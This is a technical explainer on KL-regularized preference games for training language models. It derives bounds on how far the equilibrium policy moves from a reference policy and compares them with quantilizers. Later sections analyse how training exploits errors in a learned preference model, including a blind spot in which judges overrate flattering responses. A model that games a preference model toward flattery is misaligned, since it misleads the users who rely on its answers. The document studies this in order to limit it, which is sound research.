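# KL-regularized preference games and anchoring to a reference policy

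## What is a preference game, and what does a reference policy add to it?

A preference game is a mathematical setting for training a language model on human comparisons. Two players each choose a policy, which is a way of answering prompts, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer to the other player's. The goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the version researchers apply to language models, each player also receives a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) set out this approach for language models, and later papers have largely kept its formulation.

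A preference game is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A preference game uses the comparisons directly instead of scoring each response individually.

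### Preferences and win rates

More exactly, a policy π is the probability distribution over responses that a model gives for a prompt. The mathematics works the same way for each prompt, so the formulas below leave the prompt out. For two responses y and y', the true preference P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. One of the two has to win, so

P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1,

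and a response ties with itself at 1/2.

People can't compare every possible pair of responses, so training relies on a preference model P̂, a learned estimate of P. Munos and colleagues suggest prompting a language model to choose the better of two responses, then fine-tuning it on human choices. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built their preference model this way in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They labelled the two responses A and B and used the model's probability of answering "A" as P̂. They also shuffled the order of the responses in the training data, because such models can favour the first one.

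The win rate of a policy π against another policy π', written P(π ≻ π'), is the probability that people prefer a response drawn from π to one drawn from π'. Similarly, P(y ≻ π') is the win rate of a single response y against π'.

A reward model also implies preferences between pairs, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which sets P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any difference into a probability. The response with the higher reward is preferred more than half the time, so the model always implies a ranking and cannot represent preferences that don't fit one.

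In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂, the second y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Each person's preferences are consistent, but two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 2/3. To represent these preferences, a scalar reward would have to satisfy r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁), which is impossible.

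*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys a result that explains what a reward model does with such data. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in choosing rewards, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of beating a randomly drawn comparison response. If annotators see all pairs equally often, that average is 1/2 for each of the three responses. They all get the same reward, so the fitted model predicts a coin flip for every pair and no longer shows the cycle.

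*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles of this kind in human preference data. It is less clear how much better a preference model is than a reward model in practice. Ye and colleagues trained one of each from the same starting model on the same data. On reasoning questions, the preference model picked the better response 80.7% of the time against the reward model's 74.2% when both started from a small Gemma model, and 94.8% against 87.8% when they started from a larger Llama model. In the other categories, the two were about equally accurate. Reasoning questions tend to have right answers, so the gain there probably comes from processing both responses together and has little to do with cycles.

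### The game without a penalty

In the basic game the first player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π'). The second chooses π' and receives the rest, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The first player looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π, min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that one exists when the set of responses is finite. Because the game is symmetric, each player wins with probability 1/2 at equilibrium, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

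In the three-response cycle, a policy that always gives the same response loses two times in three to the response that beats it. A policy that gives each response with probability 1/3 wins half the time against any policy, and it is the equilibrium. If one response beats all the others by majority, a policy that always gives that response is an equilibrium. The idea predates language models, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to Kreweras and Fishburn in voting theory, where such a policy is called a "maximal lottery". Researchers studying learning from comparisons rediscovered it as the "von Neumann winner".

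Munos and colleagues use a second cycle to contrast this with reward maximization. Their population has three types of people in nearly equal shares. When one type is slightly rarer than the others, the policy that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward puts all its probability on one response, and when the same type becomes slightly more common, all of it jumps to a different response. The equilibrium probabilities stay near 1/3 throughout and shift only in proportion to the change in the population. (This comparison has no KL penalty on either side. A penalty would smooth the reward maximizer's jump as well.)

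One defect of the basic game is that it can have many equilibria. If people were indifferent between all responses, every policy would be an equilibrium.

### The penalty

The penalty measures distance from the reference policy π_ref by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), summed over all responses y.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio, the factor by which training has raised or lowered a response's probability. The divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the responses that π produces, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two policies agree, and infinite if π can produce a response that π_ref never would. A policy that always gives one response, to which the reference policy gave a probability of 1%, has a divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. A policy that drops responses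 making up half of the reference policy's probability, and keeps the rest in their old proportions, has a divergence of only log 2 ≈ 0.7 nats.

Munos and colleagues subtract the first player's divergence from the payoff and add the second player's:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π, π_ref) + τ · KL(π', π_ref).

The penalty strength τ is a positive number, and a larger τ keeps both players closer to the reference policy. The last term has a plus sign but penalizes the second player, because the second player tries to minimize the whole expression. Each player therefore maximizes its win rate minus τ times its own divergence from the reference policy. The opponent's penalty does not depend on what the player does, so it does not affect the player's best choice.

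The KL penalty applies to both players. If it applied only to the first, the game would be asymmetric. Its solution would in general be a pair of different policies, and a developer would have two language models to train. With the penalty on both sides, P_τ(π ≻ π') and P_τ(π' ≻ π) still add up to 1, and Ye and colleagues prove that both players end at the same policy. An opponent without the penalty could also drift to responses on which the preference model is unreliable, and a win rate against such an opponent means little.

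The guarantee changes its meaning, though. At the regularized equilibrium π*, no rival does better than 1/2 after penalties. Written out in plain win rates, this says

P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ · KL(π*, π_ref) − τ · KL(π', π_ref).

No policy that is at least as close to the reference policy as π* can beat π* more than half the time, but a policy further away may well do so.

The penalty also leaves only one equilibrium in games that would otherwise have several. A player's win rate is linear in its own policy and KL divergence is strictly convex, so win rate minus penalty is strictly concave and can have only one peak. Each player therefore has exactly one best reply to any given opponent. Suppose the game had two equilibria. In a constant-sum game, combining the first player's policy from one equilibrium with the second player's policy from the other gives another equilibrium, so the first player's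 policies from both equilibria would be best replies to the same opponent. Since there is only one best reply, the two policies are identical. The same argument holds for the second player.

Munos and colleagues give another proof that shows why the equilibrium is unique. When they compare two candidate equilibria, all the preference terms cancel, leaving −τ times a sum of KL divergences between the candidates. This must be zero, so the candidates are identical. The result therefore holds for any τ above zero, whether or not the preferences are cyclic. If people are indifferent between all responses, the single equilibrium is π_ref itself.

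### The form of the equilibrium

The best reply has an explicit formula, which Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use as the starting point for their algorithm. Fix the opponent π'. The player chooses probabilities π(y) that sum to 1 so as to maximize

Σ π(y) · P(y ≻ π') − τ · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, so the derivative with respect to π(y) has the same value c for every response:

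P(y ≻ π') − τ · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − τ = c.

Solving for π(y) gives π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π') / τ ), where the sign ∝ means that one still has to divide by a constant to make the probabilities sum to 1. At equilibrium the opponent plays the same policy, so

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ ).

The equilibrium policy π* is the reference policy with each response's probability raised or lowered according to how well that response does against π* itself. Because π* appears on both sides of the equation, finding it means solving for a fixed point. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe this equilibrium as the common target of the algorithms in this field and use its name from economics, the quantal response equilibrium.

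We can apply the formula to the earlier three-response cycle, with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that strongly favours y₁.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Win rate against π* | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.60 | 0.492 | 0.603 |
| y₂ | 0.30 | 0.437 | 0.174 |
| y₃ | 0.10 | 0.572 | 0.223 |

The response y₃ more than doubles its share because it beats y₁, which the opponent mostly plays. The response y₂ loses to y₁, so its share shrinks. Without the penalty, each response would get a share of 1/3. The penalty keeps the policy well short of that even split, at about 0.09 nats from the reference policy.

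RLHF has a formula of the same shape. With a scalar reward r and a scalar penalty strength β, the usual objective is to maximize the average reward minus β · KL(π, π_ref), and the derivation above goes through with r(y) in place of P(y ≻ π'):

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ).

Here the right-hand side does not contain the policy, so the solution is explicit once the reward is known. In the cycle, a reward model fitted to equally frequent comparisons gives all responses the same reward, so the solution is π_ref for any β. The two formulas differ even when a Bradley–Terry reward describes people's preferences perfectly, because one has a reward in the exponent and the other has a win probability. Ye and colleagues point out that the formulas would match for a Bradley–Terry population if the payoff were the log-odds of winning, log( P / (1 − P) ), because the game would then split into two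 separate reward-maximization problems. With the win probability as payoff, the exponent always lies between 0 and 1/τ, which limits how far the equilibrium can move from π_ref.

The equilibrium can be computed, at least in principle. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, comes within 8/(τ²(T + 1)) nats of it after T exact updates. Each update improves the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy.

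### Why anchor to a reference policy

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty, neither of which is the convenience of uniqueness. First, the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, for instance because that policy produced the responses that annotators compared. Second, developers may know that the reference policy is safe and want the trained model to stay near it.

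On the first motive, Ye and colleagues argue that a preference model is only "locally accurate", and that a policy under heavy optimization pressure will exploit its unreliable estimates. They interpret the penalty strength as a measure of how far one trusts the preference model, and add that developers usually find its value by trial and error.

The accuracy motive requires a reference policy that resembles the source of the comparison data. This is not always the case, since developers also collect responses from stronger proprietary models, as Ye and colleagues mention. The safety motive instead requires a reference policy that behaves well, and it would apply even if the preference model were perfect.

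Errors in a preference model matter most when they are one-sided, as with a blind spot, which is a class of responses that the model rates far higher than people would. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured several likely blind spots. They rewrote ordinary responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then compared people's choices with those of four reward models and three proprietary language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o. Across all these features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness the reward models did so more than half the time. The 39.4% counts disagreements in both directions, so not all of it reflects blind spots. For flattery the direction is clear, because the language-model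 judges chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. These judges compare two responses directly, as the preference model in the game does.

Training with P̂ in place of P solves the fixed-point equation with the wrong win rates in the exponent. A flattering response that P̂ overrates gains probability exactly as a better response would, and it gains more when τ is smaller. The KL penalty depends only on how far the policy is from the reference policy, so it is the same whether the policy moved there because people like the responses or because P̂ overrates them. The question is how much a stronger penalty, by limiting that distance, also limits the exploitation of errors in the preference model.

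## How far from the reference policy can the equilibrium move?

There is a limit to how far the regularized equilibrium can move from the reference policy, and it depends only on the penalty strength τ. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing methods treat the learned preference model P̂ as if it were the truth. The limit does not require that assumption, because it is the same whether P̂ is accurate or badly wrong.

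Let π* be the regularized equilibrium of the game with payoff P̂. The derivations assume that P̂ takes values between 0 and 1 and that P̂(y ≻ y') + P̂(y' ≻ y) = 1. The second assumption can fail if P̂ is biased towards whichever response comes first, but averaging over both orders restores it.

### The bound on KL divergence

At equilibrium no rival does better than 1/2 after penalties. The reference policy is one of these rivals, and its own penalty is zero, so

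P̂(π* ≻ π_ref) ≥ 1/2 + τ · KL(π*, π_ref).

Rearranging gives

τ · KL(π*, π_ref) ≤ P̂(π* ≻ π_ref) − 1/2.

A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the right-hand side is at most 1/2, and therefore

KL(π*, π_ref) ≤ 1/(2τ).

A player could always return to π_ref and avoid the whole penalty. So at an equilibrium π*, the penalty cannot exceed the win rate gained by staying away from π_ref, which is at most 1/2. The intermediate inequality is often more useful than the final one. If τ is 0.1 and P̂ prefers π* to π_ref 70% of the time, the KL divergence between them is at most 2 nats.

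Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves an identity that turns the inequality into an equation. The fixed-point formula for π* says that the win rate P̂(y ≻ π*) equals τ · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant. Substituting this into the payoff shows that any policy π, playing against π*, gets exactly 1/2 − τ · KL(π, π*) after penalties. For π = π_ref this becomes

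P̂(π* ≻ π_ref) − 1/2 = τ · [ KL(π*, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π*) ].

In the three-response cycle with τ = 0.1, π* beats the reference policy 51.7% of the time. The two divergences are 0.087 and 0.080 nats, which add up to the expected 0.167.

For strong penalties a different argument gives a tighter limit. Write f(y) for P̂(y ≻ π*), hold f fixed, and consider the policies

π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( λ · f(y) ).

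At λ = 0 this is π_ref, and at λ = 1/τ it is π*. Differentiating the divergence along the way gives

d/dλ KL(π_λ, π_ref) = λ · Var(f),

where the variance is over responses drawn from π_λ. A quantity that stays between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the derivative is at most λ/4. Integrating from 0 to 1/τ gives

KL(π*, π_ref) ≤ 1/(8τ²).

This bound is smaller than 1/(2τ) when τ is above 1/4. It also shrinks when the win rates are close together, to R²/(8τ²) if they span a range of width R. In the cycle, the win rates run from 0.437 to 0.572, which gives a bound of 0.23 nats. The actual divergence is 0.09 nats, and the general bound 1/(2τ) is 5 nats.

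### The bound on the density ratio

KL divergence is an average, so even a modest value allows some responses to become far more probable than they were under π_ref. A policy 5 nats from π_ref could give 41% of its probability to a class of responses that had a probability of one in a million under π_ref. The KL bound alone would allow this at τ = 0.1, but the exponential form of the equilibrium rules it out.

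To see why, take the logarithm of the fixed-point formula, with Z for the normalizing constant:

log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = P̂(y ≻ π*)/τ − log Z.

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π*. The left side becomes KL(π*, π_ref). On the right, π* wins half the time against itself, so the first term becomes 1/(2τ). Hence log Z = 1/(2τ) − KL(π*, π_ref), and substituting this back gives

log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = KL(π*, π_ref) + ( P̂(y ≻ π*) − 1/2 )/τ.

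Both terms on the right are at most 1/(2τ), so the density ratio is at most e^(1/τ). The first term is nonnegative and the second is at least −1/(2τ), so the ratio is at least e^(−1/(2τ)). Any response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability at the equilibrium.

The formula also explains why y₁ gained a little probability in the cycle even though it loses to π* slightly more often than it wins. A response gains probability whenever its win rate against π* is above 1/2 − τ · KL(π*, π_ref). With τ = 0.1, that threshold is 0.491, and the win rate of y₁ is 0.492.

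Kang gives the range of density ratios as e^(−1/τ) to e^(1/τ), which holds for the best reply to any opponent. The tighter lower limit above holds only at the equilibrium. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) derives its learning guarantees from the same property and remarks that earlier work had largely overlooked it. Ahmed and colleagues also use the range. In their game, an adversary picks both the rival policy and a preference model from a plausible set. They can restrict the adversary to rivals that keep at least a fraction e^(−1/τ) of each response's reference probability. This excludes no best reply, because the best reply keeps at least that fraction under every preference model in the set.

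Adding up over responses extends the upper limit to classes. If a class makes up a fraction q of the reference policy's output, it makes up at most

q · e^(1/τ)

of the equilibrium's. At τ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so a class with one chance in a million under π_ref ends with at most 2.2%. If q is above e^(−1/τ) the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing.

For weak penalties, the exponent 1/τ is close to the best possible. Suppose that under P̂ a rare group of responses always beats every common response, and a single, far rarer response always beats that group. If the group's reference probability is somewhat above e^(−1/(2τ)), the equilibrium π* puts almost all its probability on the group, and its divergence from the reference policy is not far below 1/(2τ). The single response then wins nearly every comparison with π*, so both terms in the formula are near their maximum.

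### A comparison with quantilizers

Limits on the density ratio have a precedent in AI safety. In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a decision rule for an agent whose utility function may omit things people care about. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, and picks at random from the top few percent ranked by expected utility. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

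The reasoning carries over directly. Picking from the top 10% multiplies an action's probability by 10 or reduces it to zero. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. If no density ratio exceeds M, the expected cost Σ π(y) · c(y) is at most M times the reference policy's expected cost. For the equilibrium, M is e^(1/τ). On this measure τ = 1 corresponds to picking from the top 37%, and τ = 0.1 to picking from the top 0.0045%. Nobody has to know what the cost is, so the guarantee covers harms that P̂ misses altogether. (What a blind spot costs in win rate is a separate calculation.)

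MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cost guarantee. A KL penalty is therefore an inefficient way to cap the density ratio, since most responses stay well below the cap at the equilibrium. But the equilibrium stays closer to π_ref on average. A quantilizer with the cap e^(1/τ) has a KL divergence of exactly 1/τ from π_ref, at least twice that of the equilibrium.

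The guarantee also has the quantilizer's weaknesses. MIRI notes that a quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on the choice of base distribution. It limits expected cost only to a multiple of the base distribution's, so the limit is high if that cost is already large. Quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games. The density-ratio bound similarly weakens if a developer applies the game to each turn of a conversation separately. Each turn allows a factor of e^(1/τ), so n turns allow e^(n/τ). Ten turns at τ = 1 therefore allow as much as one turn at τ = 0.1.

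### Changing the penalty strength

A smaller τ loosens the bounds, but this alone doesn't show that the equilibrium itself moves further away. It does, or at least it never moves closer. Take a weak penalty τ_w and a strong penalty τ_s, with equilibria π_w and π_s, and let K_w and K_s be their divergences from π_ref. Each policy is the equilibrium of its own game, so neither can lose to the other there after penalties:

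P̂(π_w ≻ π_s) ≥ 1/2 + τ_w · (K_w − K_s)

P̂(π_s ≻ π_w) ≥ 1/2 + τ_s · (K_s − K_w).

The left-hand sides add up to 1, so adding the two lines gives

0 ≥ (τ_w − τ_s) · (K_w − K_s).

The first factor is negative, so K_w must be at least as large as K_s. The argument still works when τ_w is zero, so no penalized equilibrium is further from π_ref than any unpenalized one. In the cycle, the unpenalized equilibrium is 0.24 nats from π_ref, so the divergence never exceeds 0.24 nats, even as τ approaches zero and the bound 1/(2τ) grows without limit.

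The total divergence changes monotonically with τ, but the probability of a particular response need not. In the same cycle, the probability of y₁ is 0.600 under a very strong penalty, rises to 0.603 when τ is 0.1, and falls towards 0.333 as the penalty vanishes. A developer who strengthens the penalty to suppress one kind of response may therefore get more of it over some range of τ.

Since K_w is at least K_s, the first of the two inequalities gives P̂(π_w ≻ π_s) ≥ 1/2. Under the model used in training, the policy with the weaker penalty therefore wins at least half the time, and by Kang's identity it wins more than half the time unless the two policies are the same.

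If a developer trains at several values of τ and ranks the resulting policies by their win rates under P̂, the weakest penalty always ranks first, even if the extra movement away from the reference policy is entirely toward responses that P̂ overrates. Because comparisons under P̂ never favour a stronger penalty, the case for one has to rest on other evidence, such as fresh human comparisons or a judge not used in training.

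### How large the bounds are

The table gives the bounds for four penalty strengths. Munos and colleagues used the smallest, 0.008, in their summarization experiments. The KL bound is 1/(8τ²) for τ = 1 and 1/(2τ) for the rest. The last column gives the reference probability above which the density-ratio bound no longer guarantees that a class of responses stays below 1% of the output.

| τ | Bound on KL(π*, π_ref), in nats | Bound on the density ratio, e^(1/τ) | Reference probability above which a class may exceed 1% |
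|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.7 | 1 in 270 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 22,000 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.05 | 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1 in 49 billion |
| 0.008 | 62.5 | 1.9 × 10⁵⁴ | 1 in 2 × 10⁵⁶ |

At τ = 1 the equilibrium is barely distinguishable from the reference policy. The limit on the density ratio there is actually 1.9, because the tighter KL bound also enters the formula for the ratio. At τ = 0.1 the density-ratio bound still limits the equilibrium, but a developer would find it hard to use. To be 95% confident that a class of responses is rarer than 1 in 2.2 million, the developer would have to draw about 6.6 million responses from the reference policy and find none of that class. At τ = 0.05 the required sample is about 150 billion responses.

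At τ = 0.008 the bounds permit nearly anything. Suppose that π_ref gives each token of a 60-token response a probability of 37%, so that the whole response has a probability of about e^(−60). A policy that almost always gave this response would be about 60 nats from π_ref, which is within both bounds. The equilibrium may be much closer to π_ref than 62.5 nats. Its distance depends on P̂, and the bounds are too loose to give a useful estimate.

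### Exact and approximate equilibria

All of this holds for the exact equilibrium, which a trained network only approximates. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that a policy's value is not a convex function of the network's parameters, so training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium without further assumptions. Their convergence proof for plain self-play with policy gradients requires, among other conditions, a sufficiently strong penalty.

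They measure the shortfall of a policy π by the most that any rival can gain over 1/2 against it after penalties. Call this amount ε. Repeating the first derivation with π_ref as the rival gives

KL(π, π_ref) ≤ (1/2 + ε)/τ,

so the KL bound degrades gently. The density-ratio bound does not. Take τ = 0.1 and an exact equilibrium, and move 0.1% of its probability to a single response that had a probability of 10⁻¹² under π_ref. The density ratio of that response is now at least a billion, more than 45,000 times the limit, yet ε is still below 0.005. A policy can be very nearly an equilibrium and give some rare responses far more probability than the bound allows, provided that it doesn't give them often.

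It is uncertain how close practical training comes to the equilibrium. With τ = 0.008, the convergence bound that Munos and colleagues prove for Nash-MD only guarantees that the policy is within 12.5 nats of the equilibrium after 10,000 exact updates. They trained their networks for 10,000 steps, but each was a single gradient step, whereas each exact update solves a whole optimization problem.

By Kang's identity, the equilibrium policy's win rate against π_ref under P̂, minus 1/2, equals τ times the sum of the divergences in each direction. A developer can estimate the win rate and both divergences by sampling. If the two sides of the equation clearly differ, the network is not at the equilibrium. Agreement is weaker evidence, because other policies can also satisfy the equation.

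## Does the penalty limit how far errors in the preference model are exploited?

The KL penalty limits how far training exploits errors in the preference model P̂, but the limit is useful only when the errors are small compared with the penalty strength τ. If P̂ is badly wrong about a rare class of responses, training with a penalty four times as strong as the one Munos and colleagues used can still produce a policy that loses three out of four comparisons to the reference policy.

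### The overstated win rate

Let π̂ be the regularized equilibrium of the game with payoff P̂. This policy is the target of training, and the limits on distance above apply to it. Let π* now stand for the regularized equilibrium of the game with the true preference P as payoff, and with the same reference policy and τ. π* would be the target if the preference model had no errors.

Write E for the error of the preference model in a single comparison:

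E(y, y') = P̂(y ≻ y') − P(y ≻ y').

Under both P̂ and P, the two responses' chances of winning add up to 1. If P̂ overrates y against y', it therefore underrates y' against y by the same amount:

E(y, y') = −E(y', y).

E(π, π') is the average error when the first response comes from policy π and the second from policy π', which is the amount by which P̂ overstates the win rate of π against π'. The average error of a policy against itself is zero, because each pair of responses is equally likely in either order and swapping them flips the sign of the error.

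The overstatement of π̂ against π* has an exact formula. To derive it, take the fixed-point formulas of the two equilibria in logarithmic form:

τ · log( π̂(y) / π_ref(y) ) = P̂(y ≻ π̂) + constant

τ · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = P(y ≻ π*) + constant.

The two constants differ, but neither depends on y. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reference policy, and writing P̂ as P + E gives

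τ · log( π̂(y) / π*(y) ) = P(y ≻ π̂) − P(y ≻ π*) + E(y, π̂) + constant.

Now average this equation over responses drawn from π̂, average it again over responses drawn from π*, and subtract the second average from the first. The constant disappears. The left side becomes τ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. The terms with P become

P(π̂ ≻ π̂) − P(π̂ ≻ π*) − P(π* ≻ π̂) + P(π* ≻ π*) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0,

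and the error terms become E(π̂, π̂) − E(π*, π̂), which equals E(π̂, π*) because E changes sign when its arguments swap places. The result is

P̂(π̂ ≻ π*) − P(π̂ ≻ π*) = τ · [ KL(π̂, π*) + KL(π*, π̂) ].

The amount by which P̂ overstates the win rate of its own equilibrium policy against the true one equals τ times the distance between the two policies, summed over both directions. This amount is positive unless the policies are identical. The true preferences cancel out of the formula, so it holds even if they contain cycles.

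By Kang's identity, π̂ falls short of a draw against π* in the true game by τ · KL(π̂, π*) after penalties. By the same identity, π̂ appears to beat π* in the game with payoff P̂ by τ · KL(π*, π̂) after penalties, but this advantage is illusory. P̂ therefore overstates π̂'s result against π* by the sum of the two amounts.

A weaker penalty does not necessarily mean less exploitation, despite the factor τ, because the distance between the policies also depends on τ and can grow faster than τ shrinks. The formula can't be used as a diagnostic, since computing π* requires knowing P, but it does turn a bound on the size of the errors into a bound on the damage.

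### When no comparison is far wrong

Suppose that no comparison is wrong by more than ε, so that E(y, y') always lies between −ε and ε. Since E(π*, π*) is zero, the overstatement equals

E(π̂, π*) = Σ [ π̂(y) − π*(y) ] · E(y, π*).

Let D be the sum of |π̂(y) − π*(y)| over all responses. The overstatement is then at most ε · D. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts each of the two KL divergences at D²/2 or more, so the identity makes the overstatement at least τ · D². Together these give

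τ · D² ≤ ε · D, and therefore D ≤ ε/τ.

Putting this limit on D back into ε · D bounds the overstatement by ε²/τ. It can't exceed ε either, because it is an average of errors that are each at most ε. Hence

P̂(π̂ ≻ π*) − P(π̂ ≻ π*) ≤ the smaller of ε and ε²/τ.

The bound contains ε² because an error must both move the policy and distort the estimated preference for the responses the policy moved towards. The penalty limits the movement to ε/τ, and the distortion is at most ε. With τ = 0.1, the overstatement is at most 0.1 percentage points if errors are at most 1 point, and at most 2.5 points if errors are at most 5 points.

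The overstatement can scale with the square of the error, as the bound does. Suppose there are two responses, equally likely under π_ref, and people are indifferent between them, but P̂ prefers the first with probability 1/2 + ε. The equilibrium π̂ then has log-odds of ε/τ in favour of the first response. For small ε, the overstatement is about ε²/(4τ), a quarter of the bound.

The published result closest to this bound is in *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026), which bounds how far the equilibrium of a two-player game with a KL penalty moves when the estimated payoff differs from the true one. The players may have different payoffs and end at different policies. Summed over both players, the distance D is at most 2/τ times the error. In a preference game both players have the same policy, so each moves by at most ε/τ, as above. The proof uses the same cancellation, which comes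 from the change of sign when the players swap places. Horwitz and colleagues obtain the same sum of two KL divergences when they compare any two policies within a single game, and use it to show how quickly training converges.

Zhang and colleagues also use a more lenient measure of error. They take each response's average error against the equilibrium of the true game, written E(y, π*) here, and use the largest of these averages instead of the largest error in any single comparison. The derivation above still holds with this smaller number, and for random errors the difference is large. If π* spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 responses, and the errors are independent with a typical size of 10 points, a given response's average error is typically about 0.1 points. The worst of a million responses would be off by about half a point. Training can therefore gain little by exploiting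 random noise in a preference model, but it can still exploit a blind spot, where the errors all have the same sign and do not average out.

Two other results from their paper give a guarantee against every rival, and not only against π*. First, a player who uses some policy instead of its best reply loses τ times the KL divergence from the policy to the best reply. Second, if two policies both have the exponential form and their exponents differ by at most d for every response, their KL divergence is at most d²/2. Under the true preference, the best reply to π̂ has the exponent P(y ≻ π̂)/τ, while π̂ itself has P̂(y ≻ π̂)/τ, so d is at most ε/τ. In the true game, then, no rival can gain more than

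ε²/(2τ)

over a draw against π̂, after penalties.

All these bounds improve on the trivial ones only when ε is small relative to τ. The bound on the overstatement is nontrivial only when ε is below τ. At the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used for summarization, it becomes trivial once the error on any relevant comparison reaches 0.8 percentage points. Real preference models sometimes have much larger errors. On flattery, the language-model judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested differed from people's choices by 25 to 35 percentage points. With an error of 30 points, the penalty improves the bound only if τ is above 0.3.

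Errors can also change what a policy does without lowering its win rate much. Ahmed and colleagues warn of a "fragile consensus", in which a policy favours responses whose advantage is too slim to distinguish from noise, so that a small error reverses the ordering. Suppose again that two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and that people prefer the first 49% of the time while P̂ puts it at 51%. With τ = 0.008, the first response gets 78% of the probability instead of 22%. With τ = 0.1, it gets 52.5% instead of 47.5%, so the stronger penalty prevents most of the reversal. But even a complete reversal lowers the win rate by at most one point, because people hardly care which of the two responses they get. The win rate falls a lot only if P̂ is wrong about responses that people clearly dislike.

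### A blind spot

Let g be a class of responses to which the reference policy gives a small probability q, and let all other responses be ordinary. A response in g always beats an ordinary response under P̂ but never does under P. Under both, two responses from the same class each win with probability 1/2.

Let m be the share of g in the trained policy π̂. A response in g meets another response from g with probability m, and wins half of these comparisons. It meets an ordinary response with probability 1 − m, and under P̂ it wins all of these. An ordinary response loses every comparison with g and wins half of the rest. The two win rates under P̂ are

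P̂(g ≻ π̂) = m/2 + (1 − m) = 1 − m/2

P̂(ordinary ≻ π̂) = (1 − m)/2 = 1/2 − m/2.

The difference is exactly 1/2, whatever m is. By the fixed-point formula, training therefore multiplies the odds of g by exactly e^(1/(2τ)):

m/(1 − m) = q/(1 − q) · e^(1/(2τ)).

The class takes half of the probability when the factor e^(1/(2τ)) equals (1 − q)/q, which happens at

τ = 1 / ( 2 · log( (1 − q)/q ) ).

If the class has reference probability q = 10⁻³, it takes more than half of the output once the penalty strength τ falls below 0.072. For q = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is τ = 0.036. Making the class a thousand times rarer only halves the threshold, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of q. At τ = 0.008, the odds grow by a factor of about 10²⁷, so any class with a reference probability above about 10⁻²⁷ takes more than half of the output.

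The true win rate of π̂ against the reference policy follows from the shares of g in each. People prefer ordinary responses, so the policy that produces more of g loses, and

P(π̂ ≻ π_ref) = 1/2 − (m − q)/2.

At the half-mass point this is about 0.25. Under P̂, the same policy beats the reference policy about 75% of the time. The table below gives the shares and true win rates for other penalty strengths.

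| τ | Share of g if q = 10⁻³ | True win rate against π_ref | Share of g if q = 10⁻⁶ | True win rate against π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 49.4% | 0.001% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 43.6% | 0.015% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 48.9% |
| 0.03 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 94.5% | 2.7% |

For the rarer class, lowering τ from 0.1 to 0.05 does almost no damage, but lowering it further to 0.03 destroys the policy. Results at one penalty strength are therefore weak evidence of what happens at a slightly lower one.

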